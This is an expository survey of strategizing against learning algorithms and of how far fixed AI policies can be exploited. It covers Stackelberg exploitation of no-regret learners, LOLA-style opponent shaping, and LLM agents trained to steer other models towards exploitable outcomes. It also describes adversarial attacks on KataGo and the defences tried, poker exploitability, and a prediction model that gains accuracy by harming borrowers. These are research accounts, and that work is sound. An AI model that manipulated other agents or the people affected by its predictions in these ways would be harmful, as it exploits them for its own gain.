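*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that an optimizer facing a no-regret learner, meaning one whose external regret is sublinear, can always get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value per round, provided that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated (no mix of the learner's other actions does at least as well against every action of the optimizer). The optimizer adjusts its Stackelberg strategy slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best, and plays the adjusted strategy in every round. Any other response then lowers the learner's expected payoff by at least a fixed amount, so a learner with sublinear regret can make such responses only in a vanishing share of rounds.

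Some learners let the optimizer earn more. Deng and colleagues considered mean-based learners, which rarely play an action whose total past payoff is well below another action's. Multiplicative weights and Exp3 are both mean-based. In the following game, the first number in each cell is the optimizer's payoff and the second is the learner's. Deng and colleagues make the learner's payoff for Top and Left a small positive number, set to 0.1 here.

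| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the optimizer commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2. If it commits to Top with a probability x between 0.5 and about 0.91, the learner plays Right and the optimizer earns 2 − 4x, which is never positive in that range. If x is higher, the learner plays Left and the optimizer earns 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

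Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the action with the highest past total. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the other 500:

1. During the first half the learner plays Left, and the optimizer earns nothing. By the end, Left would have earned a total of 50, Middle −500 and Right 0.
2. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 a round. The learner keeps playing it for about 50 more rounds, until its total has fallen to 0.
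3. The learner then switches to Right. Middle would be better now, but its total is still about −450 and only reaches 0 in the last round. For about 450 rounds the optimizer earns 2 a round.

The optimizer finishes with about 900, or 0.9 per round. Learners such as multiplicative weights shift between actions more gradually, but the same plan works against any mean-based learner. The gain approaches 1 per round as the 0.1 shrinks towards 0.

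The learner finishes with about 0, as would a Stackelberg follower playing Right. Its external regret is also about 0, since over the whole game Middle and Right would each have earned 0 and Left would have earned −450. But the optimizer played Bottom in all 450 rounds in which the learner played Right, and Middle would have earned the learner 450 in those rounds. An owner who checked her program only against fixed actions would miss this.

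A milder version works in the pricing market. Suppose one shop uses fictitious play, which here means charging the best response to the average of its rival's past prices. The rival charges 4.50 for the first half of a long period and 4.10 for the second. It earns about 32.06 a week in the first half. In the second half, the learning shop's average still includes the higher prices, so it charges too much and the rival earns about 32.37. Over the whole period the rival averages 32.21, slightly above the Stackelberg value of 32.14. The learning shop has no external regret and averages 33.21, also slightly more than a Stackelberg follower would earn. Both sellers earn more because together they have kept prices a little higher.

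### Why low swap regret prevents it

Deng and colleagues found that the optimizer cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value per round in the long run if the game is constant-sum, the learner has only two actions, or the learner has sublinear swap regret. With two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret.

Grouping the rounds by the learner's action shows why swap regret matters. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the optimizer played some mix of its own actions. If Right was a best response to that mix, the optimizer's average payoff in those rounds cannot exceed the Stackelberg value, because the optimizer could have committed to the same mix. If Right was not a best response, the learner has swap regret from those rounds. When a learner's swap regret is sublinear, such rounds can make up only a vanishing share of the total.

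Blum and Mansour found a way to build such a learner from ordinary no-regret algorithms. In Hartline's version:

1. The learner runs a separate no-regret algorithm for each of its actions.
2. In each round, every algorithm recommends a mix of actions.
3. The learner chooses probabilities that reproduce themselves, so that picking an algorithm with those probabilities and following its advice leads to each action with the same probability. If the first of two algorithms recommends a 70–30 mix and the second recommends 40–60, the learner plays the first action with probability 4/7.
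4. The learner gives each algorithm the round's payoffs, multiplied by the probability of that algorithm's action.

In the game above, the algorithm for Right gives little weight to the first 500 rounds, because the learner was playing Left. Once the learner starts playing Right, this algorithm soon finds that Middle is better, and the optimizer starts losing 2 a round.

The protection slows learning. With ten actions, 10,000 rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline's bounds are about 0.03 a round for external regret and 0.10 for swap regret. A small amount of swap regret can also be worth much more to the optimizer than to the learner. In the pricing example, the learning shop's swap regret was only about 0.005 a week, but the rival earned more than its Stackelberg value by about 14 times that amount. Hartline gives a game in which this ratio can be arbitrarily large.

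Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, showed that low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient to hold an optimizer close to its Stackelberg value. If a learning algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimizer can earn R/2 more than its total Stackelberg value. That game is constructed for the particular algorithm, so the algorithm may not be vulnerable in every game its owner plays.

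Algorithms with low swap regret are not always the most profitable choice either. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that in almost every game without a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, if both players use such algorithms, at least one could earn substantially more by switching to its Stackelberg strategy.

### Private information and budgets

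These results assume that the optimizer knows the learner's payoffs. In many markets, however, the seller knows only the distribution of buyers' private values for the item, which game theorists call the buyers' types. Braverman and colleagues found in 2018, according to Hartline, that a seller can extract such a buyer's entire surplus if the buyer is mean-based.

Mansour and colleagues showed by counterexample that running a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each type does not solve the problem. They proposed a stronger measure, polytope swap regret, and proved that keeping it low is sufficient. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (2024) proves that it is also necessary for a class of algorithms that learn only from rewards, provided no type is negligibly rare.

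Mixed behaviour no longer has a unique description. Suppose a buyer has two types and each bids high half the time. The buyer may be alternating between "both types bid high" and "both types bid low", or between "only the first bids high" and "only the second bids high". The same swap can have different effects under the two descriptions.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, use the players' average joint behaviour instead. They consider every way of splitting it into pairs of strategies, one for each player, and ask how much the learner would gain by best-responding within each pair. Profile swap regret is the smallest total gain over all the splits. Keeping it sublinear is necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation in these games and in games with several moves, such as poker. They also give an efficient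 algorithm that keeps it to order √T. However, computing the profile swap regret of a given record of play is NP-hard, so an owner may have no practical way to measure how well a learner did, even one with a proven guarantee.

Budgets cause a different problem, because money spent now is not available later. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, point out that no learner with a budget can guarantee even sublinear external regret against every opponent, because it cannot predict whether saving will bring better opportunities. An optimizer with a budget can also gain by spending heavily in one phase and little in the next, so the benchmark has to allow for two phases. They construct a learner that limits any optimizer to this two-phase benchmark, up to an error of order √T, and also has low regret when the opponent's strategy is stationary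 over long intervals.

They also show that requiring low external regret over every interval of time, a remedy the previous section might suggest, does not prevent an optimizer from earning more than its Stackelberg value. In one game with three actions for each player, a gradient learner meets this condition, but an optimizer whose Stackelberg value is 1/3 can still earn 1/2 a round by switching actions whenever the learner has settled on a pure strategy.

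### Several learners

An optimizer facing more than one learner may earn less than its Stackelberg value. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives a simple example. Two learners each earn 1 if they coordinate on either (Top, Left) or (Bottom, Right). The optimizer has only one action and earns 1 only if they choose (Bottom, Right). Its Stackelberg value is 1 if the definition lets the optimizer pick the followers' equilibrium. But the learners may settle on (Top, Left) from the start, in which case they have no regret and the optimizer earns 0.

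A benchmark can overstate the optimizer's payoff even if it assumes the worst Nash equilibrium for the optimizer. In a second example, the optimizer gets at least 0 in every Nash equilibrium of the two learners. But the learners cycle through three pairs of actions that give the optimizer 0, 0 and −1, for an average of −1/3. D'Andrea proves that if the learners have low swap regret, the optimizer can guarantee itself the payoff it would get by committing first and then facing the worst correlated equilibrium among the learners.

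### Steering a rule one does not know

The optimizer in Deng and colleagues' game knew the learner's payoffs. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) prove that an optimizer without this knowledge cannot guarantee itself its Stackelberg value if it knows only that the learner has no regret. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever the optimizer does, some no-regret learner keeps it a fixed amount per round below its Stackelberg value in one of the two games. The learner does this by behaving so that the optimizer cannot tell which game it is in.

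An optimizer that knows more about the learner's update rule can do better. Zhang and colleagues show that it can first estimate the learner's payoffs and then commit to a strategy, as long as the estimation takes a vanishing share of the rounds. They give methods for two-action learners that always move towards higher payoffs, and for a family of gradient learners with known step sizes. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) instead studies an optimizer that receives advice about the learner's algorithm.

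Past behaviour can also reveal payoffs. Hartline describes a method for auctions that Nekipelov and colleagues developed in 2015. Suppose a bidder wins half the auctions and pays 1 per auction on average. With higher bids she would have won 60% and paid 1.4. If she has no regret, winning another 10% of the auctions was worth at most 0.4 to her, so she values the item at no more than 4. With lower bids she would have won 40% and paid 0.7, so she values it at 3 or more. If we allow a regret of up to 0.05 per auction, the range widens to 2.5–4.5.

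Finding the Stackelberg strategy by trial and error can take a very long time. In one family of games that Brown and colleagues constructed, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of actions when the opponent is mean-based, but only polynomially when it has low swap regret. The long memory that makes a mean-based learner open to manipulation can also make the Stackelberg strategy harder to find, because the learner's responses still reflect earlier experiments and are a poor guide to what it would do against a fixed strategy.

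Even an optimizer who knows everything may be unable to find the best plan. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, show that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan whose payoff per round against a mean-based learner is within a certain fixed amount of the best plan's, even if the optimizer may randomize. This gives the learner limited protection, because the theorem concerns the best plan in the hardest games, and a simple plan can still do well in others. The plan that earned 0.9 a round in the example above was two blocks of 500 identical moves.

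### Learners that shape other learners

A player can also include a forecast of its rival's next update in its own learning rule. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster et al., 2018) introduced this idea, now known as opponent shaping, through a method usually called LOLA. An ordinary gradient learner changes its policy in the direction that would raise its payoff if the rival's policy stayed the same. LOLA adds a term for how that change will affect the rival's next update.

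In the pricing market, let V₁ be the payoff of the shop charging p and V₂ the payoff of its rival charging r. The shop's ordinary slope is ∂V₁/∂p = 12 − 4p + r. LOLA adds

η · ∂V₁/∂r · ∂²V₂/∂p∂r,

where η is the step size the shop assumes its rival uses. The middle factor measures how much the shop gains when the rival's price rises, and equals p. The last factor measures how much a higher p makes the rival want to raise its own price, and equals 1. The shop therefore stops adjusting when 12 − 4p + r + ηp = 0. If the rival is an ordinary learner that ends up at its best response, the shop's price is

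p = 15/(3.75 − η).

With η at 0 this is the equilibrium price of 4, and with η at 0.25 it is the Stackelberg price of 30/7. With η at 0.5 the shop overestimates how strongly its rival will respond, so it charges about 4.62 and earns 31.95, less than it would have earned without a forecast. If both shops use LOLA with η at 0.25, each charges about 4.36 and earns 33.32. Both earn more than in equilibrium, at their customers' expense, even though each wrongly treats the other as an ordinary learner.

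Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in small repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, most pairs of LOLA learners learned to cooperate using something like tit-for-tat, while most pairs of ordinary gradient learners learned to defect. In matching pennies, LOLA learners settled near the equilibrium. The basic method needs the rival's payoffs and current policy, although the policy can be estimated from the rival's moves. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu and colleagues removed the need for derivatives of the rival's learning updates. They treated the rival's whole course of learning as one long game and trained the shaping agent on its own total reward over that game.

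Segura, Hailes and Musolesi adapted that approach to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). Their trained models steered other learning models towards outcomes they could exploit in repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by coordinating, shaping improved the joint result. These games have two players with two possible moves each, so they are much simpler than a market, where a model would have to infer its rivals' payoffs as well as influence their behaviour.

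Shaping may not require a special learning rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis and colleagues trained sequence models, the type of network behind language models, against varied opponents. The models learned to adapt to a new opponent within a single episode, without changing their weights. This made them vulnerable to extortion, in which an opponent rewards them just enough to keep them cooperating on unequal terms. When such models trained against each other, their attempts at extortion pushed both towards cooperation.

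## How far a fixed policy can be exploited

An opponent can practise indefinitely against a policy that has stopped learning, although it cannot change the policy itself. Many deployed programs are vulnerable to this because their owners train them once and leave them unchanged.

### Exploitability and average strength

In a two-player zero-sum game, the value of the game is what a player earns when both sides play an equilibrium. A policy's exploitability is how much more than this value a best-responding opponent earns against it. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines it, in slightly different notation, as

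exploitability of σ = max_τ u(σ, τ) − v,

where u(σ, τ) is the opponent's expected payoff when it plays τ against σ, and v is the opponent's payoff at equilibrium. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1 and a loss −1.

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average payoff |
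|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| paper | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

The value of the game is 0, so this player's exploitability is 0.25. The opponent cannot do better by mixing moves, since a mix earns an average of the payoffs in the last column.

Average strength is how well a policy does against a particular group of opponents, and a policy can score well on it while being highly exploitable. Against opponents who always play scissors, an equilibrium player earns 0 a round, the biased player earns 0.25, and someone who always plays rock earns 1. The rock player would win a tournament full of these opponents, even though always playing rock is as exploitable as a policy can be in this game. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents in this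 way.

*PokaiTrainer* (2026) compares sampling from a mix of moves with always playing the most probable one in competitive Pokémon battles. At each decision, its agent computes a mix that approximates an equilibrium. When the agent sampled from this mix, a best responder with access to the agent's own payoff estimates gained only 0.0004 per decision, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the agent always played the most probable move, the gain was 0.117. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player with a mix of 34% rock, 33% paper and 33% scissors has an exploitability of 0.01, which rises to 1 if the player always chooses rock. A version of the Pokémon agent with a different search method performed respectably against fixed opponents, but the best responder could exploit it whichever way it chose its moves.

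### Why a trained attacker gives only a lower bound

The maximum in the formula covers every policy the opponent could play. In small games, linear programming can find this maximum exactly. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, too many for this method, so researchers train an attacker and measure what it earns. The true best response earns at least as much, so the attacker's result is a lower bound on the maximum. In the table above, a researcher whose attacker had settled on rock would measure an exploitability of 0, although paper earns 0.25.

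A successful attack proves that a policy has a weakness, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it has none, because the attacker may have needed more training. In a game where a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and equilibrium play averages 0, an attacker that wins 97% of games and loses the rest averages 0.94 a game, so the policy's exploitability is at least 0.94.

Researchers can also look for weaknesses without training an attacker. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, varied the starting positions in a football video game and kept the ones where a strong program did much worse than a reference policy.

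### The attacks on KataGo

Go programs learn mainly by playing against themselves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested whether years of such training had left few weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

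The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Their training worked as follows:

1. The attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. When the attacker searches ahead, KataGo's network supplies the replies. In ordinary self-play, a program assumes that its opponent would play as it does itself.
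3. The attacker starts with random weights against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever its win rate passes a threshold, it moves on to a later version or to one that searches more.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It claimed one corner and left scattered stones in the area that KataGo controlled. Human players would regard those stones as dead, but the rules for computer Go give no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. KataGo passed anyway and the attacker then passed too, which ended the game with the attacker ahead.

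Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The attacker lost its next 1,000 games. They repeated the training against this patched version, and the new attacker learned to exploit a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured all of it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

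| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule added | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | yes | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | yes | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | no | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | no | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | no | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. More search helps KataGo, though with 50 games the last two figures could easily be off by ten percentage points. Training the second attacker took about 14% of the computation spent on KataGo, but using the attack took little. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, which is an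 enormous head start.

### Strength that does not form a ladder

Both attackers beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs. Game theorists call such a relation non-transitive, and rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case.

A rating system cannot represent a cycle of this kind. The Elo system gives each player a single number, and predicts that a player rated A beats a player rated B with probability

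1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A 97% win rate against KataGo implies that the attacker's rating is about 600 points above KataGo's, but its losses to amateurs imply a rating below theirs. The attacker's results against KataGo are therefore almost no help in predicting how it would do against anybody else, and KataGo's results against professionals did not predict its losses to the attacker.

Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. The attacks do not refute this for matches between two strong players, since the attacker is otherwise a weak player. But someone who only wants to beat a deployed program does not need to play well against other opponents.

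### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, a new network using only 32 visits won all 50 games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against an adversarially trained network using 4,096 visits.

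*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence in two later networks, which had received more than twice as much of the special training. A retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Its win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to the researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board*. KataGo's developer added positions from the new attacks to the training data, but another attacker, which used larger rings, won 56% of games against the May 2024 network even at 65,536 visits.

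The December network also had a weakness that didn't involve a ring. An attacker trained with 6% as much computation as the network won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo needed to capture a stone in return, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions blocked the capture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network received a list of the moves the rule forbade.

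For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved defender. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat all the attackers it had already met. But the last attacker, whose total training used 26% as much computation as the defender's, won 42% of games against the final defender at 65,536 visits.

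A fresh attacker that had seen none of the intermediate defenders, and had trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when the defender searched with 512 visits. It won only 4% when the defender used 4,096. Extra search therefore protected the defender well against this attacker, but poorly against the one the defender had trained alongside.

The third defence used a different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of points on the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With 32,768 visits a move, it played at about the level of the best humans. An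 adapted ring attack beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, so convolution cannot fully explain the weakness.

### Why the defences did not generalise

All nine attackers in the second experiment used rings, which differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them. A human who has understood one can handle the rest, but the defenders seem to have learned each version separately. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks never learned the general concept of a ring of stones that the opponent can capture.

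Training a program to resist every variant would require many attacks, which take a lot of computation to find. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Because defending against any one known attack took little computation, Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might produce a robust program.

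Tseng and colleagues suspect that the original weakness comes from self-play. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same misjudgements, so if it wrongly believes that rings are safe, its opponent has little reason to attack them. This is plausible, but the argument is mostly by elimination, convolution having been the other main suspect. They acknowledge that the vulnerable programs also have deep learning in common. Testing a strong Go program trained by some other method would help separate the two explanations. There appears to be no published test of that kind, nor any later one of whether KataGo's networks since May 2024 withstand a newly trained attacker.

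### Training against a population

One alternative to plain self-play is to keep earlier policies and train against a mixture of them. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) does this in a loop:

1. Measure how every policy in the population does against every other.
2. Find an equilibrium of the smaller game in which each player's only choice is which of these policies to use.
3. Train a best response to the equilibrium mix, add it to the population and return to step 1.

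If the population in rock-paper-scissors contains only rock, the best response is paper. When players can choose only rock or paper, the equilibrium is paper, so the next best response is scissors. With all three moves available, the equilibrium is an even mix, which no response can beat on average. A player who trained only against its latest policy would cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back forever.

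But exploitability fell only when the last move joined the population. Until then, the mix was "always rock" and then "always paper", each with an exploitability of 1. In a large game, the mix can likewise hold up against every policy in the population and still be exploitable by one that is missing. Step 3 also depends on finding a good best response, and the difficulty of finding one is why attacks give only a lower bound on exploitability.

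The StarCraft II program AlphaStar used a more elaborate population called a league. Its main agents trained against themselves and the league's past members. Main exploiters trained to beat the main agents, and league exploiters trained to beat the whole league. A simpler method, fictitious self-play, gives equal weight to all past versions of the opponent.

Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compared these methods in the fighting game *Street Fighter II*, along with two methods that had no population. In independent learning, both sides train against each other, and in two-timescale learning, one side learns much more slowly than the other. Ding froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The table gives results for agents on the left and right sides of the screen, with win rates averaged over three runs.

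| Training method | Best Elo rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 1082 / 1164 | 0.96 / 0.91 |
| Two-timescale learning | 1080 / 919 | 0.96 / 0.90 |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 0.97 / 0.88 |
| League | 1682 / 1503 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Practice against the game's built-in opponent only | not rated | 0.99 / 0.99 |

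By the Elo formula, the league's best left-side agent should beat the best right-side agent from independent learning about 95% of the time. The league's advantage almost disappears against a dedicated exploiter. Its left-side and right-side agents each lost 94% of games, compared with 96% and 91% for independent learning, differences within the variation between runs. The league had also trained for about 14 times as many steps. Ding reports that human players could beat the trained agents fairly consistently with a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks.

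These agents were much weaker than KataGo. Most were rated below the game's built-in opponent, which had ratings of 1395 and 1541, so it is less surprising that an exploiter could beat them. The experiment gives good evidence that population training can raise average strength, but little evidence that it reduces exploitability by much. It does not show whether a far larger league would.

Plain self-play can also produce high average strength. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this for an online strategy game, with an agent that trained only against its current self. The main reason to train a population of agents would therefore be to protect against exploitation, which ratings do not measure.

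### What equilibrium play guarantees in poker

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player with zero exploitability earns at least the value of the game against every opponent, even one who knows the full policy. The player doesn't need to predict what the opponent will do. If two poker players alternate seats, the value is zero, so an equilibrium player cannot lose money in the long run, apart from the fees the house charges.

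Training can provide this guarantee without an attacker, because when both players have low external regret, their average policies are close to equilibrium. The remaining gap, bounded earlier by 2R/T, equals the sum of the two policies' exploitabilities. Counterfactual regret minimization applies this idea at every decision point of a card game. Wang and colleagues note that programs based on it have beaten professional poker players.

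Kuhn poker, a miniature version, is small enough to check by hand. The deck has a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player checks or bets another chip. After a bet, the second player must match it (call) or fold. After a check, the second player can check, which ends the hand, or bet. If the second player bets, the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

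At equilibrium, the second player calls a bet with the queen a third of the time. Suppose the first player bluffs with a jack. Against a king, the bluff loses 2. Against a queen, it loses 2 a third of the time and wins 1 otherwise, averaging 0. The two cards are equally likely, so the bluff loses 1 on average, the same as checking and giving up.

Now suppose the second player keeps to the equilibrium except that she always folds the queen to a bet. Bluffing with the jack now loses only 0.5 chips on average. The first player holds the jack in a third of all hands, so a best response gains an extra 1/6 of a chip per hand, which is the second player's exploitability.

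If the second player always folds her queens, a first player who stays with an equilibrium policy gains nothing from her mistake. He wins more when he bluffs, but he loses the same amount on his kings because she no longer calls those bets with a queen. Equilibrium play is safe, but it can fail to profit from an opponent's errors.

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, tried to collect some of these missed winnings. They trained their agent against deliberately flawed players as well as a league, and it reads the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc hold'em, a slightly larger miniature game, it won about 1 big blind (the standard betting unit) per hand from flawed opponents, while an agent trained in a league alone won about 0.5. In Kuhn poker the figures were about 0.38 and 0.03. But the flawed opponents never adapted. They also report that the agent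 lost nothing against equilibrium players, but this is a weak test of its safety, because the player who always folds her queens loses nothing against them either.

A restricted Nash response sets this compromise with a probability p. The player assumes that the opponent follows a given model with probability p and is otherwise free to choose any policy, then plays an equilibrium of that modified game. The results against the rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock are as follows.

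| Confidence in the model, p | Response | Earns if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2/3 | each move equally often | 0 | 0 |
| between 2/3 and 8/9 | 2/3 paper, 1/3 rock | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| above 8/9 | always paper | 1/4 | 1 |

Researchers can compute exploitability exactly for Kuhn and Leduc poker, but for some larger variants they have only lower bounds from search. Murgoci and colleagues describe the strongest full-size poker programs as near equilibrium, with low exploitability. Wins against professionals cannot confirm this, for the same reason that KataGo's wins could not.

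### More than two players

With a third player, equilibrium play alone no longer protects anyone. Suppose three people each show heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others.

"Everyone shows heads" and "everyone shows tails" are both equilibria, since anyone who switched would pay 2. If Ann shows heads while Bob and Carol show tails, all three are following equilibrium policies, but Ann pays 2 every round. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium policy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy of the other.

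It is also an equilibrium for all three players to choose at random, which earns Ann 0 on average. But if Bob and Carol agree to show the same side, she is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 a round on average. No policy guarantees her more than −1. Her equilibrium payoff depends on what Bob and Carol do, and they can hurt her without giving anything up.

Researchers can still train attackers in such games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes attackers trained against Solly, an agent that plays three-player Liar's Poker. They earned about 1 a round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones, so self-play had made Solly harder to exploit, but attackers could still profit. Each attacker trained separately for one position at the table, so the test does not cover two opponents who work together.

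### Rivals who would hurt themselves

The definition of exploitability also assumes that the player loses whatever the opponent gains, which is not true of the two shops. When one shop fixes its price at 5, its rival can earn 4.125 more than at equilibrium by playing its best response, but the first shop earns only 0.75 less. At the Stackelberg price, both earn more than at equilibrium, so a price can be good even if it leaves the rival plenty to gain.

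Charging the equilibrium price of 4 does not reliably protect the shop either. If the rival gives its goods away, the shop sells 4 units and earns 16 instead of 32. The rival has no obvious reason to do this, because it earns nothing, but an attacker trained only to reduce the shop's takings would choose a price of zero. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. Self-sabotage is especially unhelpful in cooperative games, where an attacker can ruin any partner's result by refusing to cooperate, and the partner learns nothing from it.

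They instead require the attacker's policy to be a best response to some policy the other player could have. They train this attacker with a helper. The attacker simply maximizes its own reward in games with the helper, and the helper learns to play in a way that leads the attacker towards policies that hurt the victim.

A shop's best response is never a price below 3. Against a rival charging 3, a shop charging 4 earns 28. This is a more useful worst case than 16 if the rival cares only about each week's takings. It doesn't cover a rival who accepts losses for a few months to drive the shop out of business, because a price of zero is never a best response in any single week.

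## Predictions and scores that change the behaviour they measure

Forecasts and scores can change the behaviour they predict or measure, often without the competition that makes a rival respond to a shop's price. If a navigation app sends enough drivers down an empty road, the road fills up. If a bank expects a borrower to miss payments and charges her more interest, the higher bills make a missed payment more likely.

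*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The idea overlaps with Goodhart's law, but a prediction can be performative without anyone manipulating anything. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that the drivers in the first example only want to get home.

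### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for the parameters of a predictive model. The distribution map D gives, for each θ, the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. In ordinary machine learning D(θ) is the same for every θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point z, its performative risk is

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ).

A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces, so changing the model can change both the predictions and the data. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The basic theory assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution. It therefore covers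 reactions to the deployed model, but not drift or rivals who remember earlier rounds.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, an example that also works for lending. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of risky and safe borrowers. If it treated them alike, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group would miss a payment. The bank predicts a rate of 50 + s percent for the risky group and 50 − s percent for the safe group, and sets interest rates accordingly. Each point of s raises the risky group's actual rate by 0.2 points and lowers the safe group's by the same amount, so the rates become 70 + 0.2s and 30 − 0.2s percent. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a missed payment and 0 otherwise.

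| Model | s | Predicted rate, risky group | Actual rate, risky group | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to records from before the model | 20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 33.3 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The stable model predicts both rates correctly. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups and still has a lower loss, because it pushes the actual rates further from 50%, where individual outcomes are easier to predict. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this steering, as opposed to learning. The model gains accuracy by harming the risky borrowers, more of whom now miss a payment.

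### When retraining converges

If the bank starts at s = 20 and retrains on each new set of data, s goes to 24, 24.8 and 24.96. Each change is a fifth of the one before. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures the sensitivity of the data to the parameters. If the parameters change by a distance d, one can turn the old distribution into the new one by shifting data points by at most εd on average. The number β measures smoothness. Shifting a data point by a distance d changes the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, by at most βd. The number γ measures strong convexity. The loss curves upwards enough that its slope at a distance d from the minimum is at least γd.

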